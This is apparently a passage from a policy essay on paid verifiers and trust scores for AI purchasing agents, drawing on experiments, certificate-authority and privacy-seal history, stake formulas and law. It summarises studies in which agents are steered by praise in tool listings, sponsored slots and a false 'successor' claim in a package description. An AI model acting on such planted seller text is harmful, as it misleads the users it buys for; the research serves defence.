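The study had only 24 tasks, and its adviser knew the right answer and tried to mislead the agents, which is worse than most paid verifiers would do. The agents could also inspect the listings and the code themselves. But the importer's agent consults a verifier because it can't judge the translator, so it would have little basis for the second step.

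*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new models on the same shopping tasks, which Robinson and colleagues did not do. It tested agents in nine imitation marketplaces in which one product is best for the user, with and without eight familiar sales techniques, such as sponsored slots, late fees and claims of scarcity. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 79% of the time without these techniques and 17% with them.

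Newer models did better. In the general store, with little reasoning time, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 did so 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. But in a store with 2,112 products, with the same reasoning effort, it failed to buy the best product in all 50 attempts because it never looked past the first page of results. A success rate from a small store is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do in a large registry.

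### Praise and "Sponsored" labels

A tool's owner writes its description and gains whenever an agent picks the tool. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether adding praise that no one could check affects the choice. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two tools with otherwise equivalent listings. One phrase called a weather tool "world-class", and another cited endorsements from unnamed "well-known software architects".

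Four phrases of praise together raised how often the model picked the praised tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of the forecast, raised nano's picks by only 28 points. Praise also made nano more likely to pick a tool whose numerical limit was too small for the task, such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file. Nano picked such tools 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Praise never led either model to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

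Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting these data, so the 43-point result is fairly trustworthy for these two models. But the praise result for mini is based on three types of application, compared with eleven for nano. Wang also treats the results as provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases. The effect was somewhat smaller, at 35 and 31 points, in the types of application that Wang held back for a final test.

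The evidence on disclosure comes from an earlier, exploratory experiment in which five models chose between a tool with a sales-heavy listing and one with a neutral listing. A "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the models and had no measurable effect on DeepSeek-V3. Most of the models still picked the promoted tool more often than the neutral one. A general warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices, by 12 points.

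A sponsored label can affect an AI agent's choice, but a fixed penalty for a word isn't the same as judging a conflict of interest. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a sponsored tag roughly halved a product's odds of being chosen by GPT-4.1 and cut them by more than 80% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a third model showed no significant effect. All three models saw the same kind of tag, so the penalties have little to do with how biased the seller was.

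Position can outweigh the sponsored tag. In the same estimates for GPT-4.1, first place multiplied a product's odds by about 7.5 compared with the baseline position, so a sponsored product in first place still had nearly four times the baseline odds. An instruction to ignore position reduced the multiple only to 7. Similarly, when Li and colleagues moved a worse product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, purchases of it rose from 0 in 60 attempts to 48.

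A paid verdict might escape the penalty. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) highlights another finding by Allouah and colleagues, that agents that mark down "Sponsored" items reward endorsements from the platform. A verifier's pass looks much more like an endorsement than an advertisement, so a seller might gain more from buying a generous certificate than a sponsored slot.

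A label can't help an agent if nobody attaches it. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues searched public MCP servers for ads in the results that tools return to agents (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). Such ads are still rare. The researchers found more than 100,000 open endpoints and confirmed ads in the results of 226 servers. Of the 6,499 ads they examined, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the commercial relationship. A verifier's report is not an ad, but it would reach the agent in the same way, as text that the verifier's owner wrote.

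### Attribution and signatures

A registry could tell the agent who made a statement instead of labelling it as paid. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this with software packages. An agent has to add one of two packages to a project. The weaker package's description, written by its publisher, falsely claims that it is the successor to the rival and that work on the rival has stopped. In one example, the registry's own data show that the rival was updated 14 months more recently and had 69 times as many downloads. The agent still installs the weaker package.

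Louck and colleagues tested several remedies on 72 such pairs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without a remedy, the false claim misled the model every time. They also applied each remedy to several hundred ordinary pairs to see how often it changed the model's choice when there was no attack.

| Remedy | Agent misled, out of 72 | Ordinary choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Present each description as its publisher's statement | 72 | 6.2% |
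| Also warn that nobody has checked claims about other packages | 51 | 9.3% |
| Keep the false sentence, with a note that it must not decide the choice | 3 | 2.8% |
| Delete every description | 0 | 21.0% |
| Delete only the suspect sentence | 0 | 2.6% |

With attribution alone, the agent would repeat that a publisher "states" the rival has stopped development, then reason as if this were established. The note worked much better, but in the three cases where it failed, the agent mistook it for an official registry warning about the honest package.

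Adding a valid digital signature barely changed the outcome either. The false claim still misled the agent in 69 of 72 cases, and in 36 replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved only who had published the package, which was never in doubt. An agent could make the same mistake with a signed trust score.

Newer or larger models weren't reliably safer. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 chose the attacker's package in none of the 72 cases and Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. Across thirteen other models, the attack worked on about half of all decisions, and its success rate ranged from zero to almost 100% depending on the model.

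Louck and colleagues propose a rule based on *standing*, meaning whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim about its subject. A publisher may describe its own package, but it may describe somebody else's only if the platform has given it authority over that kind of fact. Software can apply this rule without finding out whether the claim is true, as long as it knows who is speaking and about whom. A language model extracts the subject from the text, and a lookup then checks whether the speaker has standing. The check flagged all 72 attacks and 6 of 645 ordinary pairs.

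Checking whether a party has standing to make a claim wouldn't reveal a verifier's conflict of interest. Verifiers make claims about other parties, so a platform that used them would have to give them authority to do so. Under that rule, it would accept a seller-paid verdict as readily as an independent one. The rule also allows what sellers write about themselves, which presumably includes boasts about certificates they bought. A platform would need to record who paid for a claim as well as who made it.

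### Reading a seller's motives from its prices

People sometimes detect a conflict of interest without any disclosure, by considering how the other side makes its money. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests whether GPT-5.1 agents do this. The test market resembles car repair. The buyer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while a full treatment costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, who can instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6.

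In one version, the seller must charge the listed price of the treatment it provides. The buyer can then subtract each treatment's cost from its price to see which one earns the seller more. If both treatments earn the same profit, the seller has no financial reason to choose the wrong one. The table uses the average prices that two groups of AI sellers set, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Sellers with no stated goal | Sellers told to maximise profit |
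|---|---|---|
| Price of cheap and full treatment | 4 and 7 | 5 and 9 |
| Seller's profit on each | 2 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Treatment that the prices encourage | Always the cheap one | Whichever the buyer needs |
| Buyer's expected gain on that basis | 1 | 3 |
| Buyers who bought | All | None |

The buyers did the opposite of what the incentives recommend. They went to sellers whose prices rewarded cheating, because those prices were lower, and avoided sellers whose prices didn't. (Both groups of sellers in fact cheated widely, so staying away from the second group did the buyers no harm. But they couldn't have learned that from the prices.)

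Experience with the same sellers didn't reliably help buyers. Over 16 rounds with profit-maximising sellers and no rule about prices, buyers who could recognise each seller from one round to the next earned $55, when staying out would have earned them $102. With sellers that had no stated goal, recognising them raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. In the single-round markets, liability was the rule that worked. When sellers had to solve the problem, every buyer took part, although sellers still overcharged.

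A verifier's fee schedule is also a pair of prices, such as $2,000 for a pass and $1,500 for a fail in the earlier example. An agent would need to subtract one from the other and recognize the incentive the difference creates, which GPT-5.1 apparently didn't do with repair prices. That result covers one model in one kind of market, and an agent explicitly told to compare the profits might manage it. But the subtraction is so simple that there is no good reason to leave it to a language model.

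Disclosure has worked better for human buyers. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran a similar market in which human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers whose AI aimed to benefit both sides took business from selfish ones, and the market became much more efficient. When buyers couldn't see it, the gains disappeared. The experiment guaranteed that the disclosure was true, and buyers didn't have to infer anything from it, but few disclosures by verifiers would have either advantage.

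### What a useful disclosure would contain

A conflict disclosure for agents should therefore include data that software outside the model can read and act on, not only a sentence for the model to consider. Wang's results give some support for this. When the listings showed limits as separate fields and left out the sales text, the share of trials in which nano picked the capable tool rose from 49% to 88%, and mini's share rose from 89% to 100%.

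The essential fields would be who paid for the verdict, who chose the verifier, and what the verifier earns from a pass and from a fail. Other useful fields would be how many other verdicts the seller ordered and what else the verifier sells to the same customer. In the example above, the software would record a difference of $500.

A conflicted verifier has a reason to leave these fields blank or fill them in wrongly. MCP already lets a tool's owner annotate it, but the annotations are optional and the protocol treats them as untrusted. A registry or payment company could fill in the payer from its own records, although one operator can hold hundreds of wallets and pay through any of them. If the payer field is blank, the software should at least assume the seller paid for the verdict, so that the verifier gains nothing by leaving it out.

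The fields also have to stay attached to the verdict. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that when models summarise a claim or save it to memory, they often drop the note that nobody has verified it. Models that later review the shortened claim are more likely to approve it. Telling models to distrust unverified claims helped some but made others refuse legitimate requests. A note that the seller paid for the check would probably get lost in the same way, so the software should store the payer with the score and pass both on.

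Finally, the software needs a rule for when to buy. If researchers had measured how often seller-paid verifiers pass bad translators, the software could convert a pass into a 77% or a 56% chance of good work and buy only if that chance was at least the 62.5% that the importer needs. Until someone measures this, an operator would have to use a cruder rule. For example, the software might accept a seller-paid pass for purchases under $100 and, above that, require a verdict from a verifier that the seller neither chose nor paid.

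The model should see the result of such a rule, like an adjusted score or a shorter list of sellers, rather than a warning label. Labels swayed some models too much and others not at all, and in Louck and colleagues' test a few agents held the platform's note against the wrong package. The agent's user should see the disclosure itself. Pouryousef and colleagues propose this for advertisements, with fields that the user's software displays beside each item whatever the model writes. An importer approving a $5,000 order could then see that the seller had paid for its own certificate, even if the agent never mentioned it.

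## Which funding and oversight rules suit agent verifiers?

Nobody has measured how often agent verifiers approve bad sellers, so it isn't enough for buyers to trust the verdicts less. They also need rules that improve the verdicts. Websites have paid for judgements about themselves since the 1990s. The market for certificates that identify websites turned out very differently from the market for seals of good privacy practice.

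### Certificate authorities

A browser treats a connection as secure based on a certificate from a *certificate authority*, a company that has checked that the applicant controls the web address. Websites are the authorities' customers, so the party being checked pays, though some authorities now charge nothing. Browser makers pay nothing for the certificates they rely on, but each keeps a list of the authorities its browser trusts and can penalize an authority by removing it. Visitors to the sites of that authority's customers then see a full-page warning, and the customers have to get certificates elsewhere.

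In 2011 the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar lost its place on browsers' lists of trusted authorities and went bankrupt. Attackers had broken in and issued 531 false certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The security firm Fox-IT found that one of them, for google.com, was used to attack about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed and cancelled some of the false certificates weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, although some were for a Mozilla site. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar permanently: it had not told Mozilla, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and people were already using them.

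Fees don't explain this failure very well. A Mozilla developer commented under the announcement that DigiNotar charged about a thousand euros per certificate, so it wasn't competing on price. An outside auditor examined it every year, yet it had weak administrator passwords, inadequate logs and no antivirus protection, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

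Mozilla was much more lenient with Comodo, another certificate authority that attackers had breached that spring. Mozilla said this was because Comodo had caught the problem and reported it immediately. Leniency on those grounds gives other authorities a reason to report their own breaches. But Comodo also had about a quarter of the market, and ENISA suggested that an authority of that size might be too large to fail.

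Symantec, which ran several well-known certificate brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, let outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a staged removal that ended in October 2018, 21 months after a public post had drawn attention to the questionable certificates. Symantec's size delayed its removal but didn't prevent it, and the company decided to sell the business to DigiCert.

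Google's Chrome browser tests whether an authority's value to users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Under this test, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject any certificate that the authority Entrust issued after 11 November 2024, citing six years of rule breaches and broken promises to improve. Google didn't have to show that any particular certificate had deceived anybody. This lower burden of proof raises the chance of getting caught (*p* in the earlier notation), because a pattern of sloppy work is much easier to prove than one dishonest verdict. Older Entrust certificates kept working until they expired, so customers didn't have to replace them immediately. Chrome dated each certificate by timestamps from public logs, so Entrust couldn't evade the cut-off by backdating.

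The threat of removal hasn't ended bad work. Google (2025) withdrew Chrome's default trust from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, and in July 2026 Chrome restricted the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional over a technical rule, according to a report on Mozilla's bug tracker (2026). The blog post *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (Unmitigated Risk, 2025) describes some authorities repeatedly failing to learn the lesson. One cause may be that websites gain little from choosing a careful authority. ENISA noted in 2011 that browsers accepted a certificate for any site from any of about 600 authorities, so a site that paid for a careful one was still exposed to mistakes by the others.

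Browser makers also hold a lot of power under this system. A reader of Mozilla's announcement objected that one organisation was acting as judge, jury and executioner while DigiNotar's innocent customers suffered. Google makes Chrome and also runs a certificate authority, so it can expel its competitors. The Symantec removal had wider support, and *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from Chromium, the project behind Chrome, describes it as a consensus among browser makers.

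### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Privacy seals had no equivalent of the browser makers, so each visitor had to work out what a seal was worth. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display one. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed any programs the site offered and checked them for spyware.

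By those tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. An untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal, so a visitor would have done better to treat the seal as a warning. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail such tests.

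A verifier can come to certify untrustworthy sites without taking bribes. Such sites can gain a lot from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. None of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 sites were in January 2006. (He had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.) TRUSTe had revoked two seals in ten years, and it had not required any changes in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since 2003.

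When an early version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. That may be true. TRUSTe's standards also covered privacy, while many of SiteAdvisor's tests were for junk mail and spyware. But TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certifications, which seems inconsistent with selling a sign of trust.

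A rival seal, BBBOnLine, came from the Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about American companies. Websites also paid for this seal, up to $7,000 a year, but only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. With numbers that small, its advantage over uncertified sites could be due to chance, but the result does suggest that charging sellers needn't attract the worst sites. BBBOnLine admitted only companies that belonged to a local bureau and had a satisfactory complaint record, and it examined them in more detail. It issued only 631 seals and later closed to new applicants.

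In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it advertised. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to report in more detail on its children's privacy programme, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order the next March. TRUSTe's chief executive said that the missed reviews were under 10% of the total and that most of those clients had a review every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014).

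TRUSTe's payment works out at less than $200 per missed review, a small part of what a large client could pay for a year. TRUSTe was penalized for departing from its own published procedure, much as the SEC penalized S&P over commercial mortgages. The case did not settle whether the certified sites deserved their seals.

### Eight possible rules

Certificate authorities were subject to public logs and a gatekeeper that could end their business, while TRUSTe was subject to neither. Agent verifiers could work under any mix of the following rules.

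| Rule | Distortion it addresses | Main cost | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of every check requested | Shopping | A fraction of a cent per entry | New names, private trial runs |
| Track records scored against outcomes | Inflation, careless testing | Collecting the outcomes | Invented outcomes, harm that surfaces late |
| Pay tied to accuracy | Careless testing | Higher fees | Buyers who misreport results, price competition |
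| Stakes | Inflation | Return lost on locked money | Verdicts that nobody can prove wrong |
| Limits on side business | Favours to valuable clients | Fewer new verifiers | Sister companies |
| Rotation or random assignment | Inflation, shopping | A fund, some badly matched jobs | Collusion, repeated entries |
| Legal liability | Inflation, careless testing | Insurance and lawyers | Disclaimers, anonymous or penniless verifiers |
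| No safe harbour for relying on one score | Operators who want an easy pass | More testing by operators | A default score that everybody uses |

The log would probably do the most for the least money. Feedback records on the Base blockchain cost about a quarter of a cent each in early 2026, and a log entry could be just as short. It would record the time, the payer, a fingerprint of the exact version under test and, later, either a verdict or a note that the seller had abandoned the check. It should leave out detailed findings, because those from an abandoned security scan would show attackers where to look. A buyer who sees that a seller ordered five checks can demand a higher score, such as 88 instead of 80 in the earlier example. Chrome rejects new certificates that lack timestamps from public logs, and shopping software could likewise ignore any verdict whose request isn't in the log.

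Sellers could still get around a log by registering the same agent under a new name, or by testing privately before ordering an official check, as banks did when they ran the agencies' rating software for free. Private testing is easy with a scanner that anybody can download, but much harder if the examiner draws secret tasks for each exam, as in the skill-testing method Chettupalli and Dingari proposed.

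Track records work only if a score predicts something definite, such as the chance that a translator's next job will be acceptable. One standard way to grade such forecasts is to square the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for a good job, 0 for a bad one) and average the results over many jobs, with lower averages being better. If half of a seller's jobs are good, a verifier that forecasts 50% averages 0.25 and one that forecasts 80% averages 0.34, so inflating scores worsens a verifier's record. But a verifier that rates only sellers who succeed 95% of the time averages about 0.05 with honest forecasts, so the comparison is fair only between verifiers of the same sellers. Separate records for seller-paid and buyer-paid verdicts would also show whether the payer makes a difference. Hood's draft standard lists score inflation as a risk, but its remedies wouldn't show buyers how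 accurate the scores were.

Gujarat combined a lottery for auditors with a central fund and repeated readings. Software can run a lottery for almost nothing, but a seller can enter it repeatedly. If a dishonest seller secretly controls a tenth of the evaluators, it has a 10% chance of drawing one of them with a single submission and a 41% chance with five. The lottery therefore also needs either the log or a rule that each version gets only one draw. Repeating tests at random would also make it safer to tie pay to accuracy, because a second verifier drawn by lot has much less reason to lie than a buyer, who may misreport results to save money.

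The most useful limit on side business is probably a ban on selling repairs to the sellers that a verifier scans. It would have to cover sister companies, since the Indian agencies that sold advice through separate subsidiaries still favoured the companies that bought it. Almost every new verifier would exceed a cap on revenue from any one client, so the cap should start only after a few years.

Under the last rule in the table, courts and contracts would treat a pass as one piece of evidence that the operator took care, not as proof. The purchasing service in the example preferred a lenient verifier because a pass freed it from liability for its customers' losses. Under this rule, it would have to consider how good the verifier was. Operators would also have to do some testing of their own. The rule would be weakest if most operators used the same default score, because following common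 practice is often a good defence.

### How large would a stake have to be?

Suppose a translator whose work is always bad can sell translations for $40 with a certificate and none without one. A verifier charges $5 for a pass. The translator can also offer a bribe, up to all the money that the certificate will bring in. With *f* for the fee, *b* for the largest possible bribe, *p* for the chance that someone exposes the false pass and *V* for the future profit the verifier would lose, the stake *S* that makes honesty pay is at least

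*S* = (*f* + *b*) / *p* − *V*

If the certificate covers one sale and the chance of exposure is 10%, a verifier with no reputation to lose would need to deposit ($5 + $40) / 0.1 = $450. One with $300 of future profit at risk would need to deposit only $150.

Most certificates cover many sales, so the stake depends on when buyers find out. In the table's middle column, each sale has a 10% chance of exposing the verifier, and sales stop when that happens. In the last column, the harm stays hidden until every sale is over, and there is a single 10% chance that anyone traces it to the certificate. *V* is zero throughout.

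| Sales under one certificate | Stake if each sale can expose it | Stake if harm surfaces only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | $450 |
| 10 | $408 | $4,050 |
| 100 | $405 | $40,050 |
| 1,000 | $405 | $400,050 |

When discovery is quick, a bad translator makes at most ten sales on average before someone exposes it, however many buyers are waiting. The bribe therefore can't exceed $400, so a stake of about $450 is enough at any sales volume. When discovery is slow, as is more likely for a tool with a hidden security flaw, the stake has to grow with the number of sales.

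If the verifier could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, locking up a $400,050 stake for a year costs it about $40,000. That is $40 for each of the 1,000 translations, which is their full price. Covering fewer sales with each certificate hardly changes the cost per sale, but finding mistakes sooner lowers it. If a second verifier retested a random fifth of certificates within two weeks, the stake would fall to about $200,000 and the verifier could have it back after two weeks, which would reduce the cost to about 77 cents per sale.

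A verifier can also lose its stake over an honest mistake unless somebody can tell mistakes from lies. A careful verifier that wrongly passes a bad translator in 2% of its certificates, each covering 100 sales, would lose about $8 per certificate on average, more than its $5 fee. It would have to raise the fee or require accusers to prove dishonesty, which would lower *p*.

Gatta and colleagues derive a similar formula for dishonest sellers, in which each seller's stake is proportional to the business it handles. They assume that a seller who cheats always loses its stake, so their formula must be divided by *p* to suit verifiers. They point out that a market could pay a return on stakes, which would make honest work more attractive.

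### What does the law already cover?

In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It covers a verifier that misdescribes its procedures, as in the TRUSTe case, but it's less clear whether it covers one that describes them honestly and is too lenient. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that the FTC's 2024 AI cases dealt with exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its AI lawyer, and not with hidden incentives. They think hidden incentives could support a claim of unfairness. The FTC's endorsement guidelines also call for disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement. The guidelines seem to cover a certificate that the seller bought, but it's unclear whether the FTC would apply them when only a machine reads the certificate.

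The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 protects individuals when businesses use reports on them to decide on credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters. Companies that sell such reports must follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. A score for a shopper's own agent might count as a report on the shopper, particularly if, like Experian's, it rests on a verified identity and a merchant uses it to refuse business, though this seems to be untested. If the Act applied, it would help shoppers who have little influence over a verifier because merchants pay for the service. It would not help a firm whose own agent got a bad score, because it protects only individuals.

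The EU's 2024 regulation on ESG ratings is a recent model for regulating a young market. These ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and two providers often disagree about the same company. The regulation requires providers to get authorisation from the EU's securities regulator, publish their methods and keep consulting out of the company that issues the ratings. Small providers get lighter rules at first. Providers may choose their own methods, and companies may still pay for their own ratings. The main rules were due to apply from July 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. Because the regulation doesn't control methods, it will probably share a weakness of the SEC's examinations, which can't correct a bad method that an agency follows faithfully.

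Private lawsuits look weaker. Edelman suggested holding certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, but an importer won't sue over $100, and verifiers can disclaim liability in their terms. Some verifiers may have no identifiable owner. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law can't hold anyone responsible for an AI's actions until it can tie each action to a person. They propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable people, with a digital certificate for every official act. For verifiers, it would be simpler, and enough, for buyers' software to ignore any verdict that a registered company hasn't signed.

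### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a *duty of loyalty* for the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents. Lawyers already owe one to their clients, whose interests they must put ahead of their own. The companies would have four obligations:

- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
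- Use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user consents to more.
- In certain high-stakes areas, such as finance, get the user's consent before the agent acts.

Congress would have to create the duty, which would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with fields such as health care and finance, where similar duties already exist. They don't think disclosure alone is enough, because users can't see the options the agent rejected.

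Verifiers don't act for the user, so the duty would apply to them only through the operator that picks them. An operator that took referral fees from a verifier would have to disclose them. But the purchasing service that earned $2 on every translation had no favoured partner and chose a lenient verifier because more passes meant more sales. The ban on steering doesn't clearly cover that choice. An added obligation to choose verifiers in the user's interest would cover it, though somebody would have to prove that a better verifier was available at a reasonable price.

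Users rarely notice such breaches and usually lose little from each, so Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to be enough. They want developers and deployers to report serious incidents to the FTC, including financial damage and unauthorised actions. Those reports could also add outcomes that sellers didn't write to verifiers' track records. The AI AGENT Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner that is still a discussion draft, would have the FTC keep a registry of trusted agent providers that meet privacy and security standards. The FTC would then be a verifier itself, with much less reason to please the firms it lists.

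### Who could enforce these rules?

Agent operators are the group most like the browser makers. Under Hood's draft, an agent's software may use a score for decisions only if it recognises the issuer, so somebody has to maintain a list of recognised issuers. A few large operators could agree on entry conditions (a public log, a named company, prompt reports of mistakes) and drop any verifier that broke them. Operators' incentives are good if wrong verdicts lose them money or customers, but worse if they own a verifier or earn commission on sales. That is a reason to want several operators to agree on each removal, as the browser makers did over Symantec.

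Registries and payment companies are better placed to supply records than to judge verifiers. A registry can refuse to display a verdict that has no log entry, and a payment company can record who paid for a check. But registries gain from more listings and payment companies from more completed purchases, so neither is a good choice to decide which verifiers are too strict. Regulators act more slowly. The FTC announced its case against TRUSTe almost two years after the last missed review in its complaint and about eight years after the first. But regulators can demand internal records, which no operator can do, and they can act against a verifier that operators find too convenient to drop.

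### Where the comparison with bond ratings fails

Several of these rules would have done little for mortgage bonds but could help agents much more. Retests, pay tied to accuracy and small stakes are practical for many agent verdicts because results show within days, although hidden security flaws, like bond defaults, can take years to appear. No law yet gives agent scores the official value that credit ratings had in bank and insurance rules, so a bad verifier is less protected from losing customers.

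Agents are also harder to police than bond issuers. The owner of an agent can abandon its record for a few dollars, which a bond issuer can't do. A tool's owner can also replace the code an hour after the scan, whereas the loans in a mortgage pool were mostly fixed once the bonds were on sale. An agent's certificate therefore has to name the exact version and expire quickly.

Verifiers also need protection from attackers. The false DigiNotar certificates were issued by intruders, whom a rule about fees wouldn't have stopped. Attackers would have a similar reason to steal the keys to a trust score that thousands of agents obey. The record of bond ratings shows how fees can bias judgement, but the certificate cases are a better guide to security, prompt reporting and removing untrustworthy verifiers.

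### Would light rules be enough?

One argument for light rules is that agents can test and switch verifiers cheaply. An agent that buys data at a cent a call can try 20 calls for 20 cents, compare the answers with another source, and drop a verifier whose scores don't match what it finds. Changing verifiers may take one line in a settings file. A buyer can also limit its losses without predicting them. In the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, each payment uses up part of a fixed trust allowance. Good feedback frees that part for the next purchase, while bad feedback removes it permanently.

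Heavy rules could also cost more than the trade is worth. If ten verifiers each hired one compliance officer at $150,000 a year, the total would equal about a fifth of the yearly value of all x402 payments on Base at the summer 2026 rate. Established firms could afford this more easily than new ones, and new firms may be the ones to develop better tests.

This argument is convincing for cheap, repeated purchases whose quality is immediately clear, but it doesn't work for rare or hidden faults. Twenty tests have a 98% chance of missing a flaw that appears once in 1,000 uses. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,000 tests, and no number of tests will reveal a flaw that stays dormant until an attacker triggers it. The argument also fails for the importer who buys only one translation, because there is no later purchase in which to use what they learned.

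TRUSTe's history also shows how slowly buyers learn. As Edelman noted, a website could show the seal to a random half of its visitors and measure the extra sales within weeks. But a visitor who got junk mail months later could hardly trace it to one site, let alone to the seal. So hundreds of sites kept renewing a seal that, by his figures, marked the worse sites. Agents that pooled their results could learn faster, but only if honest buyers could keep out records invented by sellers.

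A reasonable minimum for every verifier would be the public log, a named company behind each signature, and a field showing who paid. Together these cost well under a cent per verdict for a verifier with many customers. Random retests and stakes are worth adding when one verdict covers thousands of purchases. Regulatory authorisation makes sense mainly for verifiers whose mistakes would stay hidden for months and affect many users at once, such as security scanners for widely used tools.
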